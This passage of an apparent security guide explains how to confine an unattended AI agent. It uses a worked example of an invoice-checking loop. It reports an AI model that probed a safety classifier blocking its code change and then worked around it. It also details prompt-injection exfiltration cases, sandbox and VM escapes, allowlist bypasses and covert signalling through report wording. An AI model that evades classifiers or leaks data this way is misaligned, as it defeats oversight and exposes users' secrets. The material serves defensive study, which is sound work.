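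Zhong and colleagues found this loophole in 77 of their 290 reports. In some, the harness blocked a file read through its own tool, and the agent then printed the same file with the standard command "cat".

Many harnesses filter commands. Codex ships with 120 default rules in about 4,700 lines of code, and VS Code's Copilot with 122 rules in about 5,600. A filter examines the text of a command, but the damage depends on what the command does. To prevent deletion, a filter would have to recognise "rm", "unlink", a deletion option in "find", a Python function and many other methods. It also has to handle commands whose text reveals almost nothing about their effects, such as "python3 setup.py", which can run any code in that file. Zhong and colleagues counted 52 reports in which a filter failed because it couldn't detect what a command would do.

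People who approve commands also can't see everything a command will do. A malicious dependency can read an SSH key during an ordinary build, and the approval prompt would show only the build command. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, so they might not have looked closely even at a suspicious one.

Ana doesn't need a shell to read scanned invoices. She can add one tool that passes an open invoice to one conversion program and returns the text. This keeps the set of possible actions small, but confinement is still necessary. Conversion programs are complicated, and a malformed PDF might exploit a bug in one to run code of the sender's choosing. That code would have all the privileges of the process and could act without sending a proposal to the validator.

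### What the operating system can enforce

Operating systems offer several ways to limit a process and the programs it starts. For Ana, the most important difference between them is what they leave readable.

| Mechanism | What it blocks | What it leaves readable | What it trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | Files whose permissions exclude that account | Files open to every user, and anything Ana shares with the account | The kernel, and the permissions on each file |
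| Landlock (Linux) | Opening files outside a list of folders | Everything in those folders, and files the process already had open | The kernel, and the list |
| seccomp (Linux) | Whole kinds of system call, such as network connections | Every file the account can open, if the process may open files at all | The kernel, and the filter |
| Restricted mounts | Paths outside a specially built view of the disk | Everything in that view, even where it is read-only | The kernel, and the list of mounts |
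| Seatbelt (macOS) | Whatever its rules deny | Whatever its rules allow | The macOS kernel, and the rules |
| Container | Files, processes and networks outside the container | The container's own files and any host folders mounted in it | The host's kernel, and the container software |
| Virtual machine | The host's files and processes | Whatever the host shares with it | The hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines), its simulated devices, and the sharing settings |

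Ana's simplest choice is to run the executor under a separate user account that can read the accounts folder and write to the report but can't open her private folders. The separate account also stops the executor from reading the environment variables of her other programs. The harness stays in a different process because it needs the provider's API key and a network connection, and the executor needs neither. Ana should move payroll out of the accounts folder, since the executor could otherwise read it.

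With Landlock, a running process can add restrictions to itself but never remove them, so the executor can open what it needs at startup and then give up access to everything else. Landlock would also defeat the swap at 09:14, because the kernel applies the rule to the file it actually opens, and the tax return is outside the permitted folder. Ana has to restart the program to relax the rules, which is a minor inconvenience when the task is the same every day.

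Seccomp can't allow one file and refuse another, because its filter receives the memory address of a path but not the text stored there. It works best as an addition to Landlock, for example to stop the executor from starting programs or using the network.

The default rules also need checking, because many sandboxes exist mainly to prevent damage. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the sandbox it built for Claude Code using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap, a restricted-mount tool, on Linux. The rules also cover every script and subprocess that a command starts, which closes the shell loophole for anything they forbid. But by default they blocked only changes outside the working folder and allowed reads there. Anthropic says a compromised agent can't steal SSH keys from this sandbox, but this relies on the network restrictions. Ana claims that no proposal can cause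 the key to be read at all, so she would need to add a rule that denies the read.

Mounting a folder read-only has the same limitation. Anthropic's guide to deploying agents securely warns that a read-only code folder can still expose credentials, and suggests copying only the files the agent needs.

Every mechanism in the table except a virtual machine relies directly on the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can defeat it. gVisor reduces that risk for containers by handling most system calls in its own program, but this makes the containers slower. A virtual machine has a separate kernel, but according to Anthropic's guide, it isn't automatically more secure than gVisor, because its security depends heavily on the hypervisor and simulated devices.

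A sandbox also has to let ordinary work run. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports where a sandbox fitted the task badly, for instance by blocking tests or builds. Some harnesses then offer to rerun the failed command without the sandbox, and repeated offers push users to switch it off. Nobody is available at 09:14 to answer such an offer from Ana's program, so the program should treat a blocked command as a failure and continue to the next cycle.

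### Sandlock

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines several of these mechanisms in a sandbox that needs no administrator rights. It makes each decision at the earliest point where the answer is reliable. The kernel enforces fixed rules, such as which folders a command may read, on its own through Landlock and seccomp. When a decision depends on what a program does while running, such as which address it connects to, the kernel pauses the system call and notifies a supervisor, a separate process that makes the decision.

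The supervisor could easily have its own gap between check and use. If it inspected an address in the program's memory and then told the kernel to proceed, another thread could change the address before the kernel read it. For network calls, the supervisor instead copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself. For file paths, Sandlock avoids the problem by leaving the decision to Landlock. Sandlock refuses an operation if it can't make a decision safely, and it won't start on a kernel older than Linux 6.12.

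Sandlock can also connect commands and give each one different permissions. Ana could block the conversion program's network access, let it read only one invoice, and pass only the invoice's text to the next step. That text could still contain planted instructions, because Sandlock limits what each step can do but not what text the step passes on.

In the tests, starting a command under Sandlock took about 5 milliseconds longer than starting it normally, which would add up to roughly seven seconds a day for Ana at one command per cycle. Docker, a container system, was about 44 times slower overall. Redis, a database server, handled about 75,200 writes a second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it. The round trip for connections that the supervisor had to manage rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, which is tiny compared with the time a call to a model takes.

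All ten of Wang and Zheng's policy checks gave the right result, including refused reads outside the permitted folders. These were simple tests of whether the rules worked and did not include attempts to escape the sandbox. Wang and Zheng trust the host's kernel, the supervisor and the agent program that launches the sandbox. They recommend a small virtual machine instead for running hostile code from several customers on one server.

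### YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues' filesystem, YoloFS, checks access when a program opens a file. It sits between the agent's commands and the whole disk, so a rule for a path applies whether the request comes from a read tool, "cat" or a script inside a build. Each path has one of five settings: allow, deny, ask, read-only, or ask before writing. A folder's setting applies to everything inside it unless a more specific rule overrides it. The agent can't change the rules or approve its own requests.

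When a program touches a path marked "ask", YoloFS pauses it and shows the user the path and the operation. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses the operation. This makes it safe to leave unattended, though each unanswered question delays the cycle. Ana would do better to allow the accounts folder and deny her private folders in advance. "Read-only" would be the wrong setting for the SSH key, because she wants to prevent the program from reading it.

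The researchers gave agents 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as reading or copying a file. Some paths were inside the project, some were outside it, and others went through a symbolic link.

| Set-up | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

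YoloFS needed few interactions on average, partly because work inside the project needed no permission and one answer about an outside path covered later requests for that path. Codex needed equally few, but its prompts were about commands that had to run outside its sandbox, one of them 330 characters long.

This test measures convenience. The automated user always chose "allow", so the results don't show whether people would refuse a harmful read. Listing files outside the project also required no permission, so the agent could still learn their names. YoloFS also adds 2,700 lines of kernel code to Ana's trusted computing base, while she could write a Landlock rule in a few lines.

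### SharedRoot

A virtual machine seems to offer a cleaner boundary, because it can access only the folders the host shares with it. According to Anthropic, the host in the first version of Cowork mounted the user's chosen workspace and a settings folder in the virtual machine, and "nothing else on the host is visible". Willison (2026) welcomed this description in May, having often complained that poor documentation makes it hard to judge how far to trust a sandbox.

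On 23 July 2026, the security company Accomplish AI disclosed a flaw it called SharedRoot. The Hacker News reported that the local version of Cowork for macOS had mounted the Mac's entire disk in the virtual machine, with write access. Only root, the virtual machine's administrator account, could see the disk. The agent ran as an ordinary user, so the description looked correct from its account.

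The agent could become root, however, by exploiting a known flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel. It could then read and write files across the Mac, including SSH keys and cloud credentials, with the logged-in user's privileges. The researchers demonstrated this by connecting one folder and sending one short message, and saw no permission prompt. They estimated that about 500,000 people had been running Cowork locally.

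The kernel flaw was ordinary, and people use virtual machines in large part to contain such flaws. Anthropic describes six isolation mechanisms and says that two would still hold if an agent became root inside the virtual machine. SharedRoot shows that the limit on host files did not hold in the version that Accomplish AI tested. The hypervisor worked as designed, since it shared exactly what Cowork's settings specified.

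Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and didn't issue a fix, according to The Hacker News. A later version of Cowork avoids the problem by running in the cloud by default, but people who still run it locally remain exposed unless they harden it themselves, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*. Anthropic had earlier rejected a different Cowork escape because it required an attacker who could already run code on the host, SiliconANGLE reported in *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026). That reason wouldn't apply to SharedRoot, which began inside the virtual machine, where Cowork runs the agent's code by design.

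Accomplish AI recommends sharing only the folders that users connect, or at least making the whole-disk mount read-only. A read-only mount would stop an agent from changing the Mac's files, but the agent could still read the SSH key. The company also suggests blocking access to the features that made the kernel flaw reachable. This would help against similar flaws, but it would leave in place the mount that made this one so serious.

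Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains that in local sessions, only shell commands and the code Claude writes run inside the virtual machine. File reads run directly on the user's device, and Cowork's own permission system limits them to connected folders. Those reads depend on a validator like Ana's, and a mistake in it could expose files without anyone breaching the hypervisor. Cloud sessions reach local files through the desktop app and process them on Anthropic's servers, so the files leave the device.

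A virtual machine's security also depends on the disk image it starts from. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail*, an entry in the US vulnerability database, several versions of Claude Desktop checked only that Cowork's image existed and had the right version marker. A program already running as the user could alter the image, and Cowork would still start from it the next time.

If Ana moves her executor into a virtual machine, she can check for the SharedRoot mistake by logging in as root inside it and listing every mounted folder. She should find the accounts folder, without payroll, and nothing else from her laptop.

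## How file contents leave the machine

The harness sends every observation across B3 to the model provider with the next call, so any accounts the model reads leave Ana's laptop, even if a virtual machine shares only the accounts folder. The model doesn't have to propose sending them, so the validator can't block the transfer once it has allowed the read. With a hosted model, permission to read a file is also permission to send it to the provider. Security engineers use "egress" for any route by which data leaves a machine, and Ana's program has several such routes.

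### What the provider receives

Ana could keep the hosted model, add redaction, or run a model on her own laptop.

| Arrangement | What the provider receives | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Every observation in full, on each call that includes it | Everything the program reads, under whatever retention and access terms the provider sets |
| Hosted model with redaction | Text in which placeholders replace the sensitive values the redactor recognises | Amounts, dates, wording, and every value the redactor misses |
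| Local model | Nothing | The report, logs, viewers and any tool that uses the network |

A redactor is ordinary code in the harness that replaces sensitive values with placeholders, such as ACCOUNT_7 for an account number, before each call. Account numbers are easy to find because they have a fixed format. Names are harder, and a phrase such as "the driver who was off sick in May" identifies a person without containing a recognisable value. If Ana's files hold 3,400 identifiers and the redactor finds 99% of them, the other 34 still reach the provider. The redactor also has to process file names, search results and error messages. It can't hide the amounts, because the model needs them to check an invoice.

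Redaction also creates a new way for data to leave the machine. The harness has to replace placeholders with the real values when it writes the report, so an attacker could plant an instruction that gets the model to write the placeholder ACCOUNT_7, and the harness could then publish an account number the model has never seen. The harness should check who will read the output before it restores any values.

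A local model removes B3 but leaves the other routes open. It may also be less capable than the best hosted models, so Ana would have to test how well it checks invoices and how easily a planted instruction steers it.

If Ana keeps a hosted model, she also has to protect the address her harness sends the context to. Check Point Research found that a project's settings file could change that address in Claude Code. ETN's *Check Point löysi kriittisiä haavoittuvuuksia Anthropicin koodaustyökalusta* reports that the program could then send its traffic, including the user's API key, to an attacker's server before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic now blocks that traffic until the user agrees. Ana should keep the address with her other protected settings.

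### Five routes out

| Route | What can leave | Who could receive it | What the validator checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The whole context, on every call | The provider | Nothing after the read |
| Synced report | Every appended line | The accountant, and anyone else with access to the drive | The append, but not the upload |
| Logs and error reports | Paths, arguments and sometimes file contents | Whoever collects them, often a software vendor | Nothing |
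| Rendered documents | Whatever a script can read, or a web address can hold | Any server the document contacts | Nothing |
| A network-capable tool | Anything in its arguments | Any address the tool can reach | The proposal |

People tend to overlook crash reports. If a conversion program crashes on a scanned invoice, its crash report may include part of the invoice, and some programs upload these reports automatically. Ana can turn off the uploads or block the program's network access.

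A document can also leak data when someone opens it on another computer. If the report's format allows images from the web, the model can add an image whose address contains a supplier's bank details. When the accountant opens the report, the viewer requests that address, and the server's owner receives the details. None of Ana's controls apply on the accountant's computer, so she should limit the report to plain text without web addresses.

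### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can plant instructions in the untrusted content that get the agent to collect the private data and send it to the attacker.

Willison (2026) applies the term to ordinary Claude chat, which remembers past conversations and can fetch web pages. A page can contain hostile instructions, and Claude can leak data by including it in the address of the next page it fetches. Anthropic therefore restricted fetching to addresses that the user had typed or Claude's search tool had returned, but the researcher Ayush Paul found a flaw in this design.

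Ana's program has all three elements even without a web tool. Her accounts hold the private data, the untrusted content arrives in her inbox, and the report syncs to a shared drive. Her risk is lower than a web agent's in one respect, because a stranger who sends an invoice normally can't open that drive. But the sender might be a supplier who uses the same accountant, might have broken into the accountant's account, or might get the data through a web image that the accountant's viewer loads.

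A model with read-only permissions can still leak data. The Hacker News' *Docker Fixes Critical Ask Gordon AI Flaw Allowing Code Execution via Image* (2026) describes an assistant in Docker's desktop program that followed instructions hidden in the descriptive labels of a software image. The assistant had only read permissions, but an attacker could use it to send out details of the user's containers, mounted folders and network. Docker fixed the flaw in November 2025.

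Ana can't remove the untrusted content, because the program's job is to check invoices from strangers. She can reduce the private data it reads and restrict what it sends out. A common restriction is a list of approved destinations.

### An approved domain and an attacker's key

Claude Cowork had a list of approved network destinations, which included api.anthropic.com because the product can't work without Anthropic's own service. Anthropic reports that an outside researcher used that permission to get files out. A malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and an API key belonging to the attacker. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and uploaded them to Anthropic's file storage using the attacker's key. The proxy that checked outgoing traffic let the upload through because its destination was approved, and the files arrived in the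 attacker's account.

A network request specifies a host, a function to call there and a key that identifies the caller. A domain allowlist checks only the host, so it permits every function the host offers and every key that anyone can obtain. Anthropic now recommends thinking of an allowlist entry as a grant of every function reachable at that domain.

To fix the flaw, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to its API and passes only requests that carry the session's own token. The proxy therefore rejects requests that use a key planted in a file. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the attacker's behalf. Anthropic put the proxy in the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. An upload can still leave the machine under the session's token, but it goes to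 the user's own account.

The same kind of mistake has occurred elsewhere. Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code* reports that, until version 2.1.163, Claude Code's web tool had advance approval for all of huggingface.co, including pages that attackers controlled, since anyone can publish models there. In Claude Desktop, a crafted link could load a prompt that made Claude retrieve an earlier conversation and upload it to the attacker's storage at Anthropic. Oasis Security reports that this worked on a default installation with no tools connected, and Luz (2026) reports in *PromptFiction* that Anthropic has fixed the flaw.

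Ana's harness needs only her provider's text generation function. The harness should be the only process that can reach the provider, and it should always use her key and never take an address or a key from the context.

### A recorded approval that nothing checked

A key is safest outside the agent's reach. In Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in small virtual machines, the agent sends requests with a placeholder, and a proxy on the host replaces it with the real key as each request leaves. In November 2026, the researcher Peyton Kennedy disclosed a flaw in how the proxy replaces the placeholder in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*.

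Developers can install third-party kits, which are packaged configurations for an agent. A kit specifies which servers should receive a key, and from version 0.43.0 Docker asked the developer to approve those servers and recorded the answer. But the proxy checked only that the developer had approved the service by name, such as "Anthropic", then sent the key to whatever servers the current version of the kit specified.

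The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) describes a test in which Kennedy approved a kit whose only destination was Anthropic's API, then replaced it with a version that named his own test server. The next sandbox started without an approval prompt, and the proxy sent a dummy key to the test server. Deleting the sandbox didn't cancel the approval. The log recorded the connection as allowed but didn't record that the proxy had added a key.

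Thirteen built-in services shared the faulty code, but Kennedy tested only one. Nobody had reported an attack when the flaw was disclosed. Kennedy rated the flaw 6.9 out of 10 on the newer of two severity scales, and Docker rated it 5.6. They differed partly because they disagreed about whether to count harm to the account that a stolen key unlocks. A threat model for a key should count that harm, because attackers steal keys to get into accounts.

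Docker fixed the flaw on 30 November in version 0.55.0. According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, the proxy now enforces the approved destinations and treats an approval with no destinations as missing. PCQuest advises users to replace any key that may have leaked and to use keys with narrow permissions.

### A viewer is a second reader

Many agent programs include a pane that displays documents. Like the startup loader that Tego AI found, the pane may open files without calling the validator. It can be worse than a loader because a web page it displays can contain code.

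Noma Labs found such a flaw, called SneakPeek, in the desktop version of Claude Code, which automatically displayed any HTML file that Claude read or edited. A developer could trigger it just by asking Claude to review a report in someone else's project. As Cybersecurity360's *SneakPeek* explains, the viewer blocked scripts in small documents but displayed documents over 256 KB in a different way, and the protections didn't work properly there. A script in a large document could read SSH keys and cloud credentials and send them to an outside server, without a permission prompt.

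Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* reports that Anthropic rated the flaw 8.7 out of 10 and that the researchers bypassed the first patch. *SneakPeek* (Blanco, 2026) dates the final fix, in version 1.30096.1, to 17 August 2026.

In October 2026, Forever Security reported related flaws in the browsers built into five coding tools. An ordinary browser prevents web pages from running commands on the computer or controlling what the address bar shows, and prevents local files from reading other files. The vendors had loosened these protections so that agents could preview projects and read open pages. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* gives the results.

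| Product | What went wrong | Status at 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | A local page could read files across the disk | No fix |
| VS Code | The folder limit covered the page but not its background scripts | No fix |
| Claude Desktop | The same gap as in VS Code | Not among the products still open; Anthropic's SneakPeek fix shipped in August |
| Cursor | A web page could hide a command that the agent then asked to run | Fixed on 1 October |
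| GitHub Copilot | A page could display a false address | Fixed on 13 October, in version 1.1.29 |

In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, the attack began when a developer clicked a link the assistant had produced. The page looked normal while it collected keys and sent them out. Microsoft and Anthropic declined Forever's reports because the developer had already agreed to trust the project. Anthropic did, however, accept a report that Noma filed a day after Forever's. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, replied that developers can't use a tool on a project they don't trust, so everyone accepts the trust prompt.

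ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which was built for caution, had the same weakness. In November, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported a flaw in ChatGPT's HTML preview that let crafted content bypass the mode and send out chat data. OpenAI has patched the flaw.

Ana's program doesn't need a preview pane. If she wants to look at an invoice herself, she can convert it to plain text, or open it in a viewer that runs under the same restrictions as the executor, with scripts and network access turned off. Double-clicking an HTML invoice would open it in a program that her validator doesn't cover.

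### Safe steps that form a leak

A leak can also happen when every component applies its own rule correctly. Elad Meged of Novee Security tested agents that respond automatically to proposed changes in software projects, using three vendors' own projects and default settings. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, he describes an agent that takes commands from a stranger's bug report, gets them approved because they look harmless, and posts the output in a public discussion. Neither the check on the command nor the step that published the output compared what the command had read with who would see the output.

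Anthropic's agent leaked secrets in this test. Anthropic patched each flaw Meged reported, but he says he learned from each patch where to look next, and the last method he found needed no connection to an attacker's server. Google's tool did not enforce a restriction at execution time, which contributed to an advisory with the maximum severity score of 10. In OpenAI's Codex, one stage of a job could leave material in a shared workspace that a later stage trusted.

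Meged recommends checking trust again wherever a later step uses the data. Novee sells agents for security testing, so it has an interest in the problem looking widespread, and Meged's account gives no failure rates. But Ana's rules have the same weakness with payroll and the report, because the information about where the text came from is lost before the append.

### Labels that follow the data

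Information-flow control keeps that information. The harness attaches a label to each piece of data, carries the label over to everything derived from it, and checks the label wherever data can leave. Here a label is the set of people and services allowed to read something. If y depends on x₁ to xₙ, then

readers(y) = readers(x₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(xₙ)

so only someone who may read all of the inputs may read the result. An exit with audience E can release y only if every member of E is in readers(y).

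Suppose Ana labels her files by who may read them. Her provider and accountant may read invoices, only she and the provider may read margins.csv, which lists her profit on each product, and only she may read payroll. Since a language model can use any part of its context, the harness has to assume that each output depends on the whole context.

| Time | What happens | Who may read the context | Exit check |
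|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14 | The executor returns invoice-2207.txt | Ana, provider, accountant | B3 allows the next call |
| 09:15 | The model proposes appending the amount and due date | Ana, provider, accountant | B6 allows the append |
| 09:16 | A note in the invoice leads the model to read margins.csv | Ana, provider | B3 allows the next call |
| 09:17 | The model proposes appending "invoice checked" | Ana, provider | B6 refuses, because the accountant may not read it |

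At 09:17 the harness blocks a harmless phrase because it checks the text's source rather than its content. The same rule would block a covert signal in the order of a list. If the model had proposed reading payroll at 09:16, the harness would have had to keep the contents out of the context, because the next call would have sent them to the provider.

The rule also lets a single note from an outsider stop the report. After 09:16, the program can't append anything until the harness removes margins.csv and everything the model generated after reading it. Ana could write an exception that releases one approved kind of result, such as "paid" or "overdue", but the code that grants the exception would become part of her trusted computing base.

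Labels can also record who may have influenced the data. Ana could forbid any proposal influenced by an outsider from reading margins.csv, which would block the read at 09:16. But once an invoice is in the context, an outsider may have influenced every later proposal. With one label for the whole context, the rule would block every later read of margins.csv, so the harness needs labels on individual values to make the rule useful.

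### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a design that labels individual values by separating the plan from the data. One model sees the user's request but no untrusted content, and writes a short program to carry out the task. A second model extracts specific fields from untrusted text but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the source and permitted readers of every value, and checks a policy before each tool call.

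For Ana, the program might read each new invoice, use the second model to extract the amount and due date, compare them with the ledger, and append a line if the invoice is overdue. A note planted in an invoice could make the second model return the wrong amount, but it couldn't add a step that reads margins.csv, because the first model wrote the program before the invoice was opened.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of tasks with planted instructions in email, banking and similar settings. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee, which covers only what the policy forbids. An agent without the defence completed 84%, and CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as that agent.

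The seven-point loss comes partly from tasks that can't be planned in advance because the agent has to read something before it knows what to do, such as "carry out the actions in this email". *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a later design that lets the model plan as it goes. FIDES hides untrusted results behind variable names, so the model can pass an invoice to a tool without reading it. When the model needs a fact from the invoice, it can ask a separate model for an answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no, which leaves little room for planted instructions. The researchers found that this widened the range of AgentDojo tasks an agent could complete securely, but the agent still has to do without some of the information in the text.

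Ana would lose less than most users because her task is the same every day. She can write the plan herself and use a model only to extract the fields. The program would then no longer choose which files to read, so it couldn't investigate an odd invoice by looking through old correspondence. Whether that matters depends on how often she wants such an investigation, and she could start one herself.

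### The confinement problem

Labels control only the routes out of the machine where somebody has placed a check. Butler Lampson described this problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which considers a customer who runs another person's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Some routes are obvious, such as writing a file or sending a message. Others are legitimate outputs, such as the bill for using the program, where a few bits can be hidden in the amounts. Lampson called a route covert if nobody intended it for communication at all.

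In one of his examples, the confined program needs only permission to read. If a system doesn't let one program write to a file while another has it open, the confined program can open or close the file to signal a 1 or a 0, and an outside program can receive the signal by trying to write to the file. Blocking all the named channels wouldn't stop this, because the file lock isn't one of them. A program can also signal by varying how much computing it does, which changes how fast everything else on the computer runs.

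Modern sandboxes have failed to block some ordinary channels. Docker Sandboxes applied its allowlist to web traffic but not to name lookups, the requests that turn a site's name into a network address. OSV's *Docker Sandboxes network egress allowlist bypass via unfiltered DNS resolution* (2026) explains that a program could put data in the name it looked up, and whoever ran that domain would receive it. Claude Code had a similar problem in 2025, when it ran several network commands without asking the user. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* reports that Anthropic fixed it within two weeks.

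Docker also blocked ICMP, the protocol behind the "ping" command, but according to OSV's *Docker Sandboxes ICMP egress restriction bypass after daemon restart* (2026), it didn't reapply the block after a restart. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) and *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) list versions before 0.33.0 as affected by the two Docker flaws. Ana should therefore retest her network restrictions after every restart, including name lookups and ping as well as web traffic.

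Removing the executor's network access closes those routes, but the report still has to leave the machine. Its length, its wording and the time of each update can carry information to someone who knows what to look for. Lampson proposed letting the customer control what the program sends through such channels. Sorting the report's lines and standardising their wording provides some of that control, and Ana can also upload the report at the same time each day.

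## What changes when the loop runs without stopping

Uploading the report at a fixed time removes one hidden signal, but Ana's program still runs 1,440 cycles a day, and each could leak something or make a mistake. A failure rate that is acceptable for someone who uses a model ten times a day may be far too high for a program that never stops.

### The chance of at least one failure

Suppose every cycle has the same probability p of failing, for example by copying a salary into the report, and no cycle affects another. One cycle goes well with probability 1 − p, and n cycles all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one failure is therefore

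1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance of failure per cycle | In a day (1,440 cycles) | In a year (525,600 cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 76% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.4% | 99.5% |
| 1 in a million | 0.14% | 41% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0014% | 0.5% |

To keep the chance of a failure in a year down to 1%, Ana would need a p of about one in 52 million. She couldn't confirm such a low rate by watching the program. Under the 3/n rule of thumb, she would have to see about 157 million cycles without a failure, which would take 300 years at one cycle a minute.

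A rule that holds for every proposal avoids this problem. If the path check is sound, p is zero for the SSH key and stays zero however long the program runs. The formula matters for harm that the rules permit, such as a read of the payroll file followed by an append.

### How one cycle affects the next

Real cycles aren't independent. The exact formula is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where pᵢ is the probability that cycle i fails, given that no earlier cycle has. These probabilities can rise together when an outsider plants a file. The file stays in the inbox after the model has ignored it once, and its text stays in the context until the harness drops it, so the model generates a new response to the same planted text every minute.

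Refusals can also raise the later probabilities, because the model sees which request failed and can try a different one. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a case in which a classifier wrongly blocked a code change by an early version of the model. The model ran the classifier itself, tested parts of the input to find what triggered the block, and worked around it. Anthropic saw attempts to get around classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. A rate just below that limit would still produce about one attempt a week in a program that calls the model every minute.

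### Repeated attacks in tests

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on single attempts and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. The test was Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic has since retired it because Claude models did so well that it was no longer useful for comparing them.

The system card for Opus 5 uses a newer benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that the testers selected because they worked against many models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older model. The last column below shows what the formula for independent attempts predicts from each single-attempt rate.

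| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |

The formula overestimates the risk in every row. Rounding could explain the gap for Opus 4.7, since a true rate of 0.06% would also round to 0.1%, but not the gaps for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A likely reason is that successes cluster in certain scenarios, so further attempts on the others add little risk.

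Two other tests of Opus 5 show this clustering. In one, the model operated a computer through its graphical interface and faced 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54%), all in the same scenario. In the other, a coding test, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and the successes were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about 27 scenarios would have had at least one success.

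Ana's program does the same task all year, so it resembles a single scenario in the computer-use test, and the average success rate of 0.54% across all 14 scenarios doesn't describe it. If it resembles the weak scenario, about 7.5% of attempts would succeed, and 60 attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one success. If it resembles one of the other 13, even 200 attempts might all fail.

### Why a benchmark rate is not Ana's p

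A benchmark measures what happens when an attack is present, but most of Ana's cycles don't contain one. Her p is closer to

p = a·s + (1 − a)·e

where a is the share of cycles with planted text in the context, s is the chance that planted text causes harm in one of those cycles, and e is the chance of harm without an attack. Benchmarks can help her estimate s but not a or e. They also usually leave out her validator, which should block some of the proposals that a benchmark would count as successes.

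A benchmark rate can overestimate or underestimate s. Anthropic points out that its test attackers could practise on the exact scenarios and try many times, while real attackers usually don't know the target system and risk detection with each attempt. But the attacker in the coding test had trained against earlier models, and someone who practised on the current model might do better.

The rate also depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 in two settings, neither of them much like a folder of invoices. The model resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but in a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and 200 attempts raised that to 78.6%.

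Some published figures come from tests with safeguards that Ana's harness may lack. In a browser test, none of the 1,290 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded when Anthropic's automatic reviewer and injection detectors were on, but 3.7% succeeded without them. Even with the safeguards, the failure rate could be as high as 0.23% per attempt, according to the 3/n rule. If the true rate were that high, a loop attacked once a minute would have a 96% chance of failing at least once within a day.

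Changing the model changes s again. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. But it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared, which matters if Ana pastes in a hostile checklist.

The owner of a program that calls a model every minute also has a reason to choose a cheap model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, which is designed for quick, repetitive work, was less resistant to hidden commands than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. Most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use, so the difference may be small for Ana.

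She may have few figures to compare if she uses another developer's model. When VentureBeat compared safety documents from four developers in spring 2026, only Anthropic's showed how success rates rose over repeated attempts. She would get the most useful figure by testing her own harness with planted invoices.

### Slow leaks

A loop can also leak a secret too slowly for anyone to notice. Ana's SSH key is an Ed25519 key with a 256-bit secret part. Suppose a flaw in the validator let the program read the key once, and the key is still in the model's context. Every minute, the model appends a status line to the report, writing "checked" for 0 and "reviewed" for 1. At one bit a minute, it sends the whole secret in 4 hours and 16 minutes.

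That time assumes that nothing corrupts the signal. If something flips a fraction f of the bits at random, each line can carry on average at most

1 + f·log₂(f) + (1 − f)·log₂(1 − f)

bits. With one bit in ten wrong, this is 0.53 bits a line, and sending the key takes about eight hours. Random errors therefore slow the leak but don't stop it, because the sender can add redundancy to correct them.

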